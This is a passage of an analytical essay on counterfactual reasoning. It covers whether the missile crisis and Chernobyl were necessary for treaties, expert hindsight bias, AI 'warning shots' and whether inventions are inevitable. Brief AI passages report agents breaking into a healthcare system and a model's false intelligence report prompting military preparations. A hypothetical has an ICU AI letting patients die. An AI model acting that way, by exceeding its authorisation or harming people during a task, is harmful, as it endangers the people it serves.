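The remaining claim, that the crisis affected the treaty's timing, is fairly plausible. The crisis increased both leaders' interest in a treaty and so probably brought it forward, but nothing in the record shows by how much. A delay of fourteen months would have mattered a great deal, because Kennedy died in November 1963, and in October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power two days before China tested its first bomb. If the crisis brought the treaty forward by a year or more, it may have determined whether there was a treaty at all in the 1960s.

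Imagining the alternative in more detail does not settle whether arms control needed the crisis. The smallest change would be for Khrushchev to decide in the spring of 1962 not to send missiles to Cuba. The two governments would still have had reasons to sign because of fallout, China and West Germany. But Berlin would also have remained unsettled, and a confrontation there might have replaced the one over Cuba. A world without the Cuban crisis might therefore still have had a near-disaster, whereas the claim about AI concerns a world without one.

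### The hotline

The case that the hotline needed the crisis is much stronger. During the crisis the leaders' messages took hours to send, translate and decode. On 28 October Khrushchev had his final reply read out on Moscow radio because radio was faster than diplomatic channels. In December the United States proposed a direct link at the disarmament talks in Geneva, the Soviet Union accepted in April, and they signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The magazine editor Jess Gorkin had already campaigned for a hotline in 1960, but the crisis exposed the delays that the hotline was meant to fix, and both governments acted within months.

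The hotline also didn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. A near-disaster may be much more likely to produce agreements of this kind than limits on weapons, because governments can agree to communicate faster without trusting each other with anything valuable. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but the failure of the same two leaders to agree on inspections that year lends it some support.

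### How knowing the result changes the judgement

People who read this sequence already know that the crisis ended peacefully and that a treaty followed. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much knowing an outcome can affect people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won found reasons in the same text to expect that, and gave a Gurkha victory an average of 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the result.

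In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their answers still leaned towards the one he had told them. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate how likely various events were. When the students later tried to remember their estimates, they tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened.

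Hindsight bias affects the argument about Cuba in two ways. It makes peace in October 1962 look more secure than it did to Kennedy, and it makes the treaty that followed look like the natural result of the fright. Few people remember that no treaty followed the U-2 affair, since there was no treaty to explain.

### Experts on the thirteen days

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow used the missile crisis to test whether specialists do better. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), they asked professional observers of world politics two logically equivalent questions. They asked when a peaceful ending had become inevitable, and how likely it had been on each earlier day. They also asked when every more violent ending had become impossible, and how likely those endings had been on each earlier day.

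The crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, so an expert's two probabilities for any day should add up to 1. When the experts judged the violent endings as a single group, the sums were only slightly above 1. They gradually raised their estimates of the chance of peace as the crisis went on and lowered their estimates of the chance of violence.

Tetlock and Lebow then had experts divide the violent endings into smaller sets. The experts first separated violence confined to the Caribbean from violence that spread beyond it. They split each of these into endings with fewer than 100 casualties and endings with 100 or more, then split the deadlier endings by whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The probabilities for the six resulting kinds of violent ending added up to much more than the figure for violence as a whole. Adding the estimates for peace to this total gave sums well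 above 1, which is impossible for real probabilities.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an expert gives peace a probability of 0.7 on a certain day and violence of any kind 0.3. The same expert is then asked about six violent endings one at a time, finds each conceivable, and gives each 0.1. The probability of violence is now 0.6 and the total is 1.3, though the expert has learned nothing new about 1962 and has only thought about more ways it could have gone wrong.

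The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had found the same effect with a simpler question. Their subjects estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 per cent of deaths in the United States, but when the subjects judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 per cent. People asked about a broad category overlook much of what belongs to it, and naming a specific possibility brings to mind reasons for it.

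The higher figure for violence may be partly a correction. The experts may have underrated war when they judged it as a single category, especially since they knew it had not happened, and thinking through the alternatives is a recognised way to reduce hindsight bias. But this method has no natural stopping point, and dividing the violent endings into twenty would probably produce a higher total still. Scaling the numbers down until they add up to 1 makes them consistent (in the example, peace falls from 0.7 to about 0.54), but the result still depends on how many violent endings the experts considered, and on nobody having divided up the peaceful ones.

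### Believers in general laws

Tetlock and Lebow measured how strongly experts believed in "covering laws", general rules from which particular outcomes are supposed to follow, such as the rule that nuclear weapons make the states that have them too cautious to fight each other. They also used a questionnaire to measure the experts' need for closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Experts who believed in a law and also liked closure were the most likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have gone against it. A firm believer in deterrence would think war over Cuba was never very likely, whatever Kennedy thought at the time.

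A taste for ambiguity also had a drawback. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were more easily carried away by detailed scenarios than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. The foxes found more of the alternatives believable, so their probabilities added up to totals further above 100%. The hedgehogs' estimates were more consistent, partly because they did not take the alternatives seriously.

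Neither group offers a reliable estimate of how close the world came to war, but this matters less for explaining the treaty than one might expect. If fear moved Kennedy and Khrushchev toward the treaty, that fear came from what they believed in 1962. Their letters and remarks are better evidence of those beliefs than any later calculation of the odds.

### "It almost happened"

Experts can also judge close calls by whether they support their own theories. Tetlock studied this in a 1998 article subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right". Some close calls threatened an expert's explanation of the past, such as the claim that the Cold War had nearly turned into a nuclear war. Experts whose theories implied that this was very unlikely tended to dismiss the claim. But experts whose predictions had failed tended to welcome claims that the predictions had almost come true, because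 this protected the theories behind them. For example, a forecaster who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point out that the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who most wanted closure and simplicity.

It can be reasonable to accept or reject a close call. The Quebec vote really was close, and a good theory is a reason to doubt an unlikely story. But it is a warning sign when an expert demands strong evidence for near-misses that count against a theory and almost none for those that help defend it.

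*Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) describes how people usually agree that an event could have gone differently, then let their convictions decide what would have followed. Liberals and conservatives agree that an assassin nearly killed Ronald Reagan in 1981. They disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have survived the 1980s without him as president, and their answers followed their politics so closely that the question could have served as a measure of ideology. Nearly everyone likewise accepts that the missile crisis might not have happened, but what they think would then have become of arms control probably reflects what they already believe about governments.

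### Near-misses as arguments about AI

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) describes a case from spring 2026 that CNN had uncovered. An analyst at the American Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction.

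A false report written with AI led to preparations for an armed operation. That much happened, and it is important evidence that is alarming without any counterfactual. A nuclear war would have required three more steps: the Americans boarding or attacking the ship, China answering with force, and both governments letting the fighting escalate to nuclear war. If the chances of these steps were 50, 10 and 2 per cent, the chance of nuclear war was one in a thousand. Those figures are guesses, and one in a thousand would still be an appalling risk to take because of a false report, but "almost" suggests a much higher chance. Readers can also consider specific peaceful endings, as Tetlock and Lebow's experts did with violent ones. An officer might have checked the report, the crew might have let the Americans search the ship, or China might have responded only with a furious protest.

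Another comparison with 1962 concerns communication. The journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Australia's healthcare system in June 2026. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI told her that if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, the two governments would need a way to convince each other that nobody had ordered it. That September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for such incidents, as Lonergan (2026) explains in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of enforcement. Like the hotline, it requires little of either government, but they agreed to it without first coming close to war. This is some evidence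 that modest agreements on AI don't need a crisis like the one over Cuba, but it is little evidence about whether more demanding ones do.

The wider record of arms control also fits badly with the idea that it depends mainly on fear. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification came in the 1990s, when the danger of war between the great powers was unusually low. Wan and colleagues think such agreements require mutual trust as well as mutual vulnerability. This is an interpretation, since they did not test what caused each agreement. But a rule that serious treaties follow near-disasters would not have predicted the agreements of the 1990s.

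*The Scramble*, an essay on the governance of advanced AI, predicts that when an American president becomes serious about superintelligence, the moment will feel much more like the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis than the years of negotiation behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test ban suggests that a crisis and long preparation can both contribute to an agreement. Negotiators could finish the treaty in ten days because scientists had been working on detection since 1958 and a draft text had existed for almost a year. So there is reason to draft AI agreements now, whether governments will act only once they are frightened or might act sooner.

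## Whether safety treaties need accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not admit to an accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to warn any country that fallout might reach, and to tell it when, where and how the accident happened. The Convention on Assistance sets the terms on which countries request and provide help.

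The conventions had been in preparation for a long time. People who expect an AI disaster to produce rules for AI often cite this case because the conventions seemed to come quickly, while treaties usually take years.

### What the IAEA had ready

Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that the IAEA had a plan from 1959 for helping countries after radiation accidents. In 1963 it signed a mutual assistance agreement with four Nordic countries, and in 1967 it sent all its members model agreements. European neighbours began signing agreements with each other in 1977. The IAEA brought experts together in 1982 and 1983, and their work led to guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on notification a year later. Collins, Emmerson and Phuong (1986) report in *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* that when the IAEA's board ordered the two conventions in May 1986, it told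 the drafters to take these guidelines into account.

The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) cover who commands foreign helpers, who pays them, who is liable if they cause damage, and how to settle disputes. The assistance convention covers the same questions, but uses "shall" instead of "should" when it gives control to the country that asked for help. Experts from 62 countries finished both treaties in less than four weeks.

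Seven months before the Chernobyl explosion, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985) that most countries were unwilling to commit themselves to binding rules and had settled for guidelines. Yet 44 of 56 countries had told the IAEA in 1982 that they might need outside help after a major accident. In the drafting record, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the American delegate stated that Washington had made a proposal in 1981 but that other countries had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months.

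In 1985 and 1986, the IAEA offered much the same terms to most of the same governments, which declined to make them binding before the Chernobyl accident and agreed after it. This is unusually good evidence that the accident mattered. It was not the only change, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985 and the Soviet Union had agreed before the accident to join an IAEA system for reporting incidents. But Gorbachev's arrival does not explain why Western governments also changed their minds.

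How necessary Chernobyl was for a global assistance convention depends on the deadline. The IAEA's members first called for more assistance agreements in 1964, and the next 21 years passed without a global convention. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough forecast. If something has not happened in n years, its chance of happening in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). This is 1/23, or about 4 per cent, for 1986 alone, and 10/32, or about 31 per cent, for the ten years to 1995. So Chernobyl was very probably necessary for a convention in 1986, but there is a fair chance that one would have come by 1995 anyway. The forecast does not account for the progress of the early 1980s, so 31 per cent may be too low.

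The accident did much less to advance ideas that nobody had already prepared. Many delegations wanted governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons as well, but the nuclear powers offered only to do so voluntarily. The conventions also left out compensation for cross-border damage. Luxembourg's delegate said this omission made his government unlikely to sign the assistance convention, and a year later it had not. A broader treaty on reactor safety was still an unfinished draft in May 1993, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993). Governments adopted it in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl.

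### The claim about AI

In a 2026 study of how AI crises might change policy, Chatham House judges that a significant disruption "will likely be required to break through the current deadlock" on global AI governance. The word "likely" makes this a forecast that treaties without a disaster will be rare, so one such treaty would not refute it.

Chatham House gives Chernobyl as a precedent and says that Cold War tensions had previously blocked the conventions. Records from the time contain more ordinary explanations. GAO lists fear of lawsuits and difficulty recovering expenses, and Collins and colleagues describe a common attitude that guidance was good to have but would probably never be needed. A disaster is very effective at changing that attitude. But if governments are holding back from AI treaties because each fears that the other will gain an advantage, a disaster might not change their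 minds in the same way, and could even make them more suspicious.

The study examines three crises in detail: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, and COVID-19. Crises are clearly not enough to produce new rules, since Chatham House finds that WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but very little internationally. Studying crises cannot show whether they are needed, though, because that depends on what happens without them.

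### Sorting the cases

The table below sorts nine well-known cases. An event counts as a disaster if the world saw it as one at the time, even if it killed nobody. A treaty counts if it is binding, open to many countries and aimed at the same danger. A treaty counts as following a disaster if governments adopted it within six years.

| | Treaty | No treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster | Chernobyl (two conventions, 1986); COVID-19 (Pandemic Agreement, 2025) | Three Mile Island, 1979; Fukushima, 2011 |
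| No disaster | Antarctic Treaty, 1959; Outer Space Treaty, 1967; Biological Weapons Convention, 1972; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987; ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Unknown |

COVID-19 barely qualifies, alongside Chernobyl, as a disaster that led to a safety treaty. World Health Organization members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began and without the United States. The agreement is binding, but Chatham House points out that its guidance on fair access to vaccines and on funding is missing or non-binding. Chatham House also treats the pandemic as an example of failure.

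Three Mile Island was a partial meltdown at a power station in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people fled, although AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates the harm as too small to measure. No treaty followed within six years. But the American proposal came two years after the accident, in 1981, and the guidelines soon after that, so the accident may have helped to prepare the conventions of 1986. If the limit were eight years, those conventions would count as following Three Mile Island too.

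An earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, in Japan. The action plan that IAEA members adopted in response was not binding, perhaps partly because they already had the treaties of 1986 and 1994 and so had less left to agree on.

The ozone layer is the hardest case to place. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage this layer of the atmosphere, which blocks ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. It was an alarming measurement, but nobody could point to victims. AI Impacts credits the discovery with two treaties, the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The discovery was reported too late to have prompted the Vienna Convention, which governments adopted in March 1985. It probably helped bring about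 the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs.

The other treaties without a disaster are easier to classify, though a determined critic could dispute most of them. No disaster prompted the Antarctic Treaty. The United States had damaged several satellites with a nuclear explosion in space in 1962, but few people considered that a disaster. The Biological Weapons Convention came long after Japan had used such weapons in China during the Second World War. In 1968 an American nerve gas test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah, which turned opinion against both chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army was known to have used them on a large scale.

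These five treaties refute the strict claim that governments never agree on safety before a disaster, but most required governments to give up very little. Neither superpower had weapons in Antarctica or in orbit, the United States had already renounced biological weapons as not worth having, and few armies depended on blinding lasers. The Montreal Protocol is the important exception, because it restricted the products of a large and profitable industry. Even there, DuPont, the biggest producer, had come to support limits by the time governments signed.

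### What the table can say about necessity

Treaties followed two of the four disasters, a rate of 0.5. The lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the treaty rate without a disaster to the treaty rate after one. To calculate it, we need to know how many dangers have produced neither a disaster nor a treaty, which the table doesn't include.

If we leave the cell for cases with neither a disaster nor a treaty empty, all five cases without a disaster have a treaty. The treaty rate is then 100 per cent without a disaster and 50 per cent after one, so the lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity are both zero, and disasters appear to prevent treaties. This absurd result arises only because people remember treaties and disasters much better than dangers nobody acted on.

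With five missing cases, the treaty rate without a disaster falls to 0.5, and the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1. With 45 missing cases, the rate is 0.1 and the lower limit on that probability rises to 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. The next table gives the lower limit for three possible numbers of missing cases and for different decisions about the doubtful cases. The upper limit is 1 throughout.

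| How the doubtful cases count | 15 missing cases | 45 missing cases | 95 missing cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the first table | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The ozone hole was a disaster | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Three Mile Island was not a disaster | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Both of these changes | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| The Pandemic Agreement is too weak to count | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Rejecting the Pandemic Agreement as a case lowers the limit from 0.5 to zero if 15 cases are missing from the list, but only from 0.9 to 0.8 if 95 are missing. The number of unlisted cases therefore matters much more than whether a particular event was a disaster.

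That number is hard to find because a treaty that nobody proposed leaves no record. Some failed proposals do leave one. Around 2000, for example, France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings to produce children, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. The number also depends on whether a danger counts once or once for every year in which governments did nothing. If each year counts, nuclear accidents belong in the empty cell for most of the 1960s and 1970s. Somebody also has to decide which worries were serious enough to include.

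Existing lists don't help much. The AI Impacts list starts from alarming events, so it leaves out treaties made without one. The 128 arms control agreements listed by Wan, Tefera and colleagues include many made without a disaster, but the list leaves out dangers that never led to an agreement. A better study would start with proposed safety treaties, chosen without regard to what happened to them, and count how many succeeded with and without a disaster.

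I suspect there are many missing cases, because most proposals for international rules fail and most dangers don't even get a proposal. If so, a disaster greatly improves the chances of a treaty, and many of the treaties that followed disasters would otherwise have come later, or not at all. But even a full count would not solve the problem that disasters do not strike at random.

### The dispute over warning shots

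In discussions of AI, a "warning shot" is an event that makes people take later and larger dangers seriously. AI Impacts quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe, but many writers use the term for much smaller incidents.

Chatham House, among others, expects a shock to make action possible but not guaranteed. It says the prospects are best when the crisis has an undeniable cause and hurts all the major powers about equally, in a field where experts have authority and countries already coordinate. It also warns that the opportunity soon passes.

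Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to relying on such an event at all. She says people on her own side have often told her, "we just have to hope for warning shots." She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and she doubts one would have the expected effect. In her example, an AI system that runs machines in intensive care decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

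Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean. Her own example is ChatGPT, which persuaded her that AI with greater than human abilities would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US some months later. She says she had done most of the thinking beforehand, when she considered what it would mean for a computer to talk like a person. This supports her point about preparation. But she also changed her life because of an event that had harmed nobody, so people may need surprising evidence more than a disaster.

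*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that an AI system able to destroy humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster people survive would probably involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could reply that the danger came from bad people and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. The supplement compares this with COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic.

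That comparison is fair but limited, because the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and a disaster that investigators could clearly trace to AI might have a stronger effect. The supplement's other example, the Iraq war, may be more worrying. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock helps people who already have a plan, and after an AI disaster those might well be people who want to build more powerful AI faster.

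Other writers think concern about AI can grow without a warning shot. They point out that more people have become worried every year, and that job losses could turn voters against AI before any accident does. They also argue that industrial accidents are the wrong comparison. Politicians could safely wait until a factory or a reactor had killed other people, but an AI disaster might kill the politicians as well. Once they understand this, they should treat AI more like the threat of war. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

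The nuclear example reasonably supports the claim that leaders can become frightened without a disaster. But it does not show that they will then agree on limits, because the governments that understood the bomb earliest responded by trying to build it.

One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned mainly with human rights, opened it for signature in September 2024, and no AI disaster had prompted it. The treaty lets governments exempt anything to do with national security, so like the Antarctic Treaty it requires little of them on the matters they care about most. It is weak evidence against Chatham House's forecast, which concerns the deadlock over binding global rules.

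### Needed, or helpful to the prepared

Chernobyl is better evidence that a disaster helps produce safety treaties when institutions are ready than that such treaties require a disaster. The accident led to binding rules within five months on the two subjects for which the IAEA already had guidelines, while the broader treaty on reactor safety took eight years. Because the same accident preceded both, its size cannot explain the difference. Preparation probably explains much of it, although rules on building and running reactors are also more demanding than a promise to notify neighbouring countries of an accident.

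Preparation is not enough. The IAEA existed at the time of Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, and the World Health Organization was more than seventy years old when COVID-19 appeared. Other differences could explain why Chernobyl led to treaties much faster. Its fallout crossed many borders, whereas the harm from Three Mile Island and Fukushima fell mainly on one country. Nobody could dispute where the fallout had come from, but people did dispute the origin of COVID-19. These explanations are plausible, but with only four disasters and at least four proposed conditions, one can easily find a combination that fits. Chatham House drew its conditions from the crises it studied, so they still need testing on others.

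Drafting AI agreements now can substantially raise the chance of a treaty, whether a disaster is necessary for one or only makes one more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40 per cent chance of a serious AI disaster in the next ten years. With a draft treaty and a capable institution in place, the chance of a treaty is 60 per cent after a disaster and 15 per cent if there is no disaster. Without that preparation, the chances are 20 and 5 per cent. Preparation then raises the overall chance of a treaty from 11 to 33 per cent. If a disaster is strictly necessary, and the chance of a treaty without one is therefore zero, preparation still raises the overall chance from 8 to 24 per cent.

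Whether safety treaties strictly need a disaster matters to people deciding whether to press for a treaty now, because if they do, campaigning for signatures before one happens is wasted effort. The five treaties signed without a disaster show that one isn't always necessary. But of these, only the Montreal Protocol restricted something that powerful people were making a lot of money from, and its negotiators expected substitutes for many uses of CFCs. Governments that want to limit the most capable AI systems have no comparable substitute to offer.

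## Whether inventions are inevitable

A treaty that limits a technology can work only if governments can stop people from building what they are able to build. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that governments cannot do this for long if the technology is useful enough. They predict that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. On this view, AI systems that fully replace human workers are certain to come, and people can only hasten them or wait for someone else to build them.

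The best evidence for claims like this is that several people have often made the same invention at about the same time.

### Inventions made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and a few hours later Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing a very similar device. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart.

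The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion: an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and does not depend on any one inventor. In 1961 Robert Merton, who studied science as a social institution, went further. He argued that discoveries by several people are the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Scientists usually drop a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it, so the record hides many discoveries that two people would have made. The eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, so it could not put anybody off. As *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, other people later made the same discoveries. (The theory fits its own history. Merton (1963) found that scientists,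 lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed out the pattern, time and again.)

Cases like the telephone are unusually good evidence that a particular inventor was not necessary. Historians do not have to imagine who would have replaced Bell, because Gray also filed a telephone design with the patent office. But an inevitability claim has to hold under any realistic change, including changes much larger than the removal of one inventor, such as a change in the conditions both inventors shared. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while working on the commercial problem of sending several telegraph messages along one wire at once. Without telegraph companies willing to pay for a solution, both might have worked on something else.

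### Discovery by chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to an orchard in which a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples. Several people will reach for some of the apples and no one will reach for others, even though no apple was destined to be picked. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took up this idea in the 1970s.

If each idea has m discoverers on average, and they arrive independently of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly k people find a particular idea:

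P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, about 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Out of 1,000 ideas, about 264 would be multiples, which happens to be the number on Merton's list.

| People who find the idea | Ideas expected out of 1,000 | Cases on Merton's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
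| None | 368 | Not recorded |
| One | 368 | Not recorded |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | Fewer than 1 | 11 |

In this imaginary world, more than 40 per cent of known discoveries are multiples, and more than a third of the ideas are never found. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with luck playing a large part in discovery. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's, and concludes that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate. His 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors gave the most support to chance, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

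The model covers a fixed period, but people go on searching after it ends. Suppose ideas have an average of one discoverer per decade. The share that nobody has found is 37 per cent after ten years, 5 per cent after thirty and less than 1 per cent after fifty. So even if luck determines whether an idea is discovered in a particular decade, its discovery is nearly certain within half a century, provided people keep looking. Simonton's result is therefore much stronger evidence against a fixed date for an invention than against its coming eventually.

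The Poisson model also fits the bottom row of the table badly. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same excess of discoveries with many discoverers in four datasets, including Simonton's own list of 1,434 multiples. They reject the model but still think Merton was right that breakthroughs are inevitable.

Their data fit at least as well with a less sweeping conclusion, that some ideas attract far more searchers than others and many are never found. An idea with an average of three discoverers has only a 5 per cent chance of being missed, while one with an average of 0.1 has a 90 per cent chance. A mixture of the two produces a few discoveries with many discoverers and a large number of ideas that nobody finds. The lists include only ideas that somebody found, so they cannot show how many were missed, just as a list of treaties cannot show how many dangers never led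 to one.

### Famous ideas and ordinary ones

Researchers can avoid relying on lists by counting how often scientists beat each other to a result. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2 per cent said somebody had anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being anticipated during a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists normally deposit each protein structure in a shared database before they publish it, which reveals when two teams worked on the same one. That happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. Among American patents, the figure was at most 0.02 per cent.

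If a project takes a year and the risk that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Most ordinary papers would therefore have no replacement for at least twenty years.

If the original inventor had not made an important invention, someone else probably would have. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it within twenty years is 12 per cent. This explains how two or more teams could have invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, as Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, even though duplicated patents are very rare. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of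 disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) reports a consistent result. All ten of the landmark papers it examined, which the usual measure of originality had badly underrated, belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, although its definition includes one team publishing the same breakthrough in two papers.

Clancy thinks the ideas least likely to have been found anyway are those whose importance nobody could see beforehand, since few people were looking for them. Lemley writes that inventions only one inventor came up with often resulted from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

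Political barriers have separated groups of scientists, which provides something like an experiment. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides lost touch, and the subjects of their papers grew less similar every year. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the United States who might help. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries are fairly sure to be made however history goes, but the more specialized ones are not.

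### Whether America needed railways

Somebody would very probably have invented the railway without George Stephenson, the British engineer most closely associated with it. Most historians thought railways had been indispensable to American growth. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel tried to measure how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if nobody had invented them.

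Robert Fogel calculated the "social saving" of American railways, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without trains. He assumed that farmers would have sent their crops by wagon to the nearest river, lake or canal, and that boats would have carried them from there. Freight rates were often lower by boat than by train, so he added the costs those rates leave out: damaged cargo, loading and unloading, wagon journeys at each end, slower delivery, and the large stocks merchants would have needed because northern waterways froze every winter. For crops travelling from the Midwest to the East and South, the saving came to about 73 million dollars, or 0.6 per cent of national income.

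The journey from the farm to the first market was a bigger problem, because wagons were expensive. Fogel therefore proposed about 5,000 miles of new canals that engineers could have built, and allowed for better country roads. His estimates for all agricultural freight stayed below 3 per cent of national income, and extending the method to other freight gives roughly 5 per cent. He thought these figures were, if anything, too high, since farmers would have settled closer to water. He concluded that no single innovation had been vital to economic growth in the nineteenth century.

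Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016 with a different model. They measured each county's "market access", which counts every other county it could trade with, giving more weight to those that were large and cheap to reach. A new line between two cities can improve the market access of a county it doesn't pass through. They compared changes in market access with changes in the price of farmland between 1870 and 1890. When they then removed all the railways from the model, farmland lost about 60 per cent of its value, equivalent to losing about 3.2 per cent of national income a year. That is only slightly more than Fogel's comparable figure, but in their model his extra canals would have made up for little of the loss.

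Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg found a much larger effect when they included manufacturing. They estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railways. Fogel's method assumes that resources are already worth no more in one use than in another. But suppose a factory worker paid $1 adds $1.30 of value, because something such as expensive credit stops the factory from hiring more people. If a railway lets the factory expand, the economy gains an extra 30 cents per dollar of added wages, and this gain does not appear in transport costs.

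In an economy growing at 4 per cent a year, these losses are equivalent to the following delays.

| Estimate | What it covers | Loss in 1890 | Equivalent delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fogel | Agricultural freight | Just under 3% | About 8 months |
| Fogel's method, extended | All freight | About 5% | About 16 months |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Agriculture | 3.2% | About 10 months |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Manufacturing as well | About 25% | About 7 years |

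The delays assume that the economy would have grown at the same rate without railways, which favors Fogel. Even so, economists disagree about how much railways mattered, not about whether America would have grown at all. They have excellent records of prices, routes and harvests, yet their estimates of the effect of this one familiar technology still differ by a factor of five or more. The answer depends heavily on whether the model holds the rest of the economy fixed when the railways are removed.

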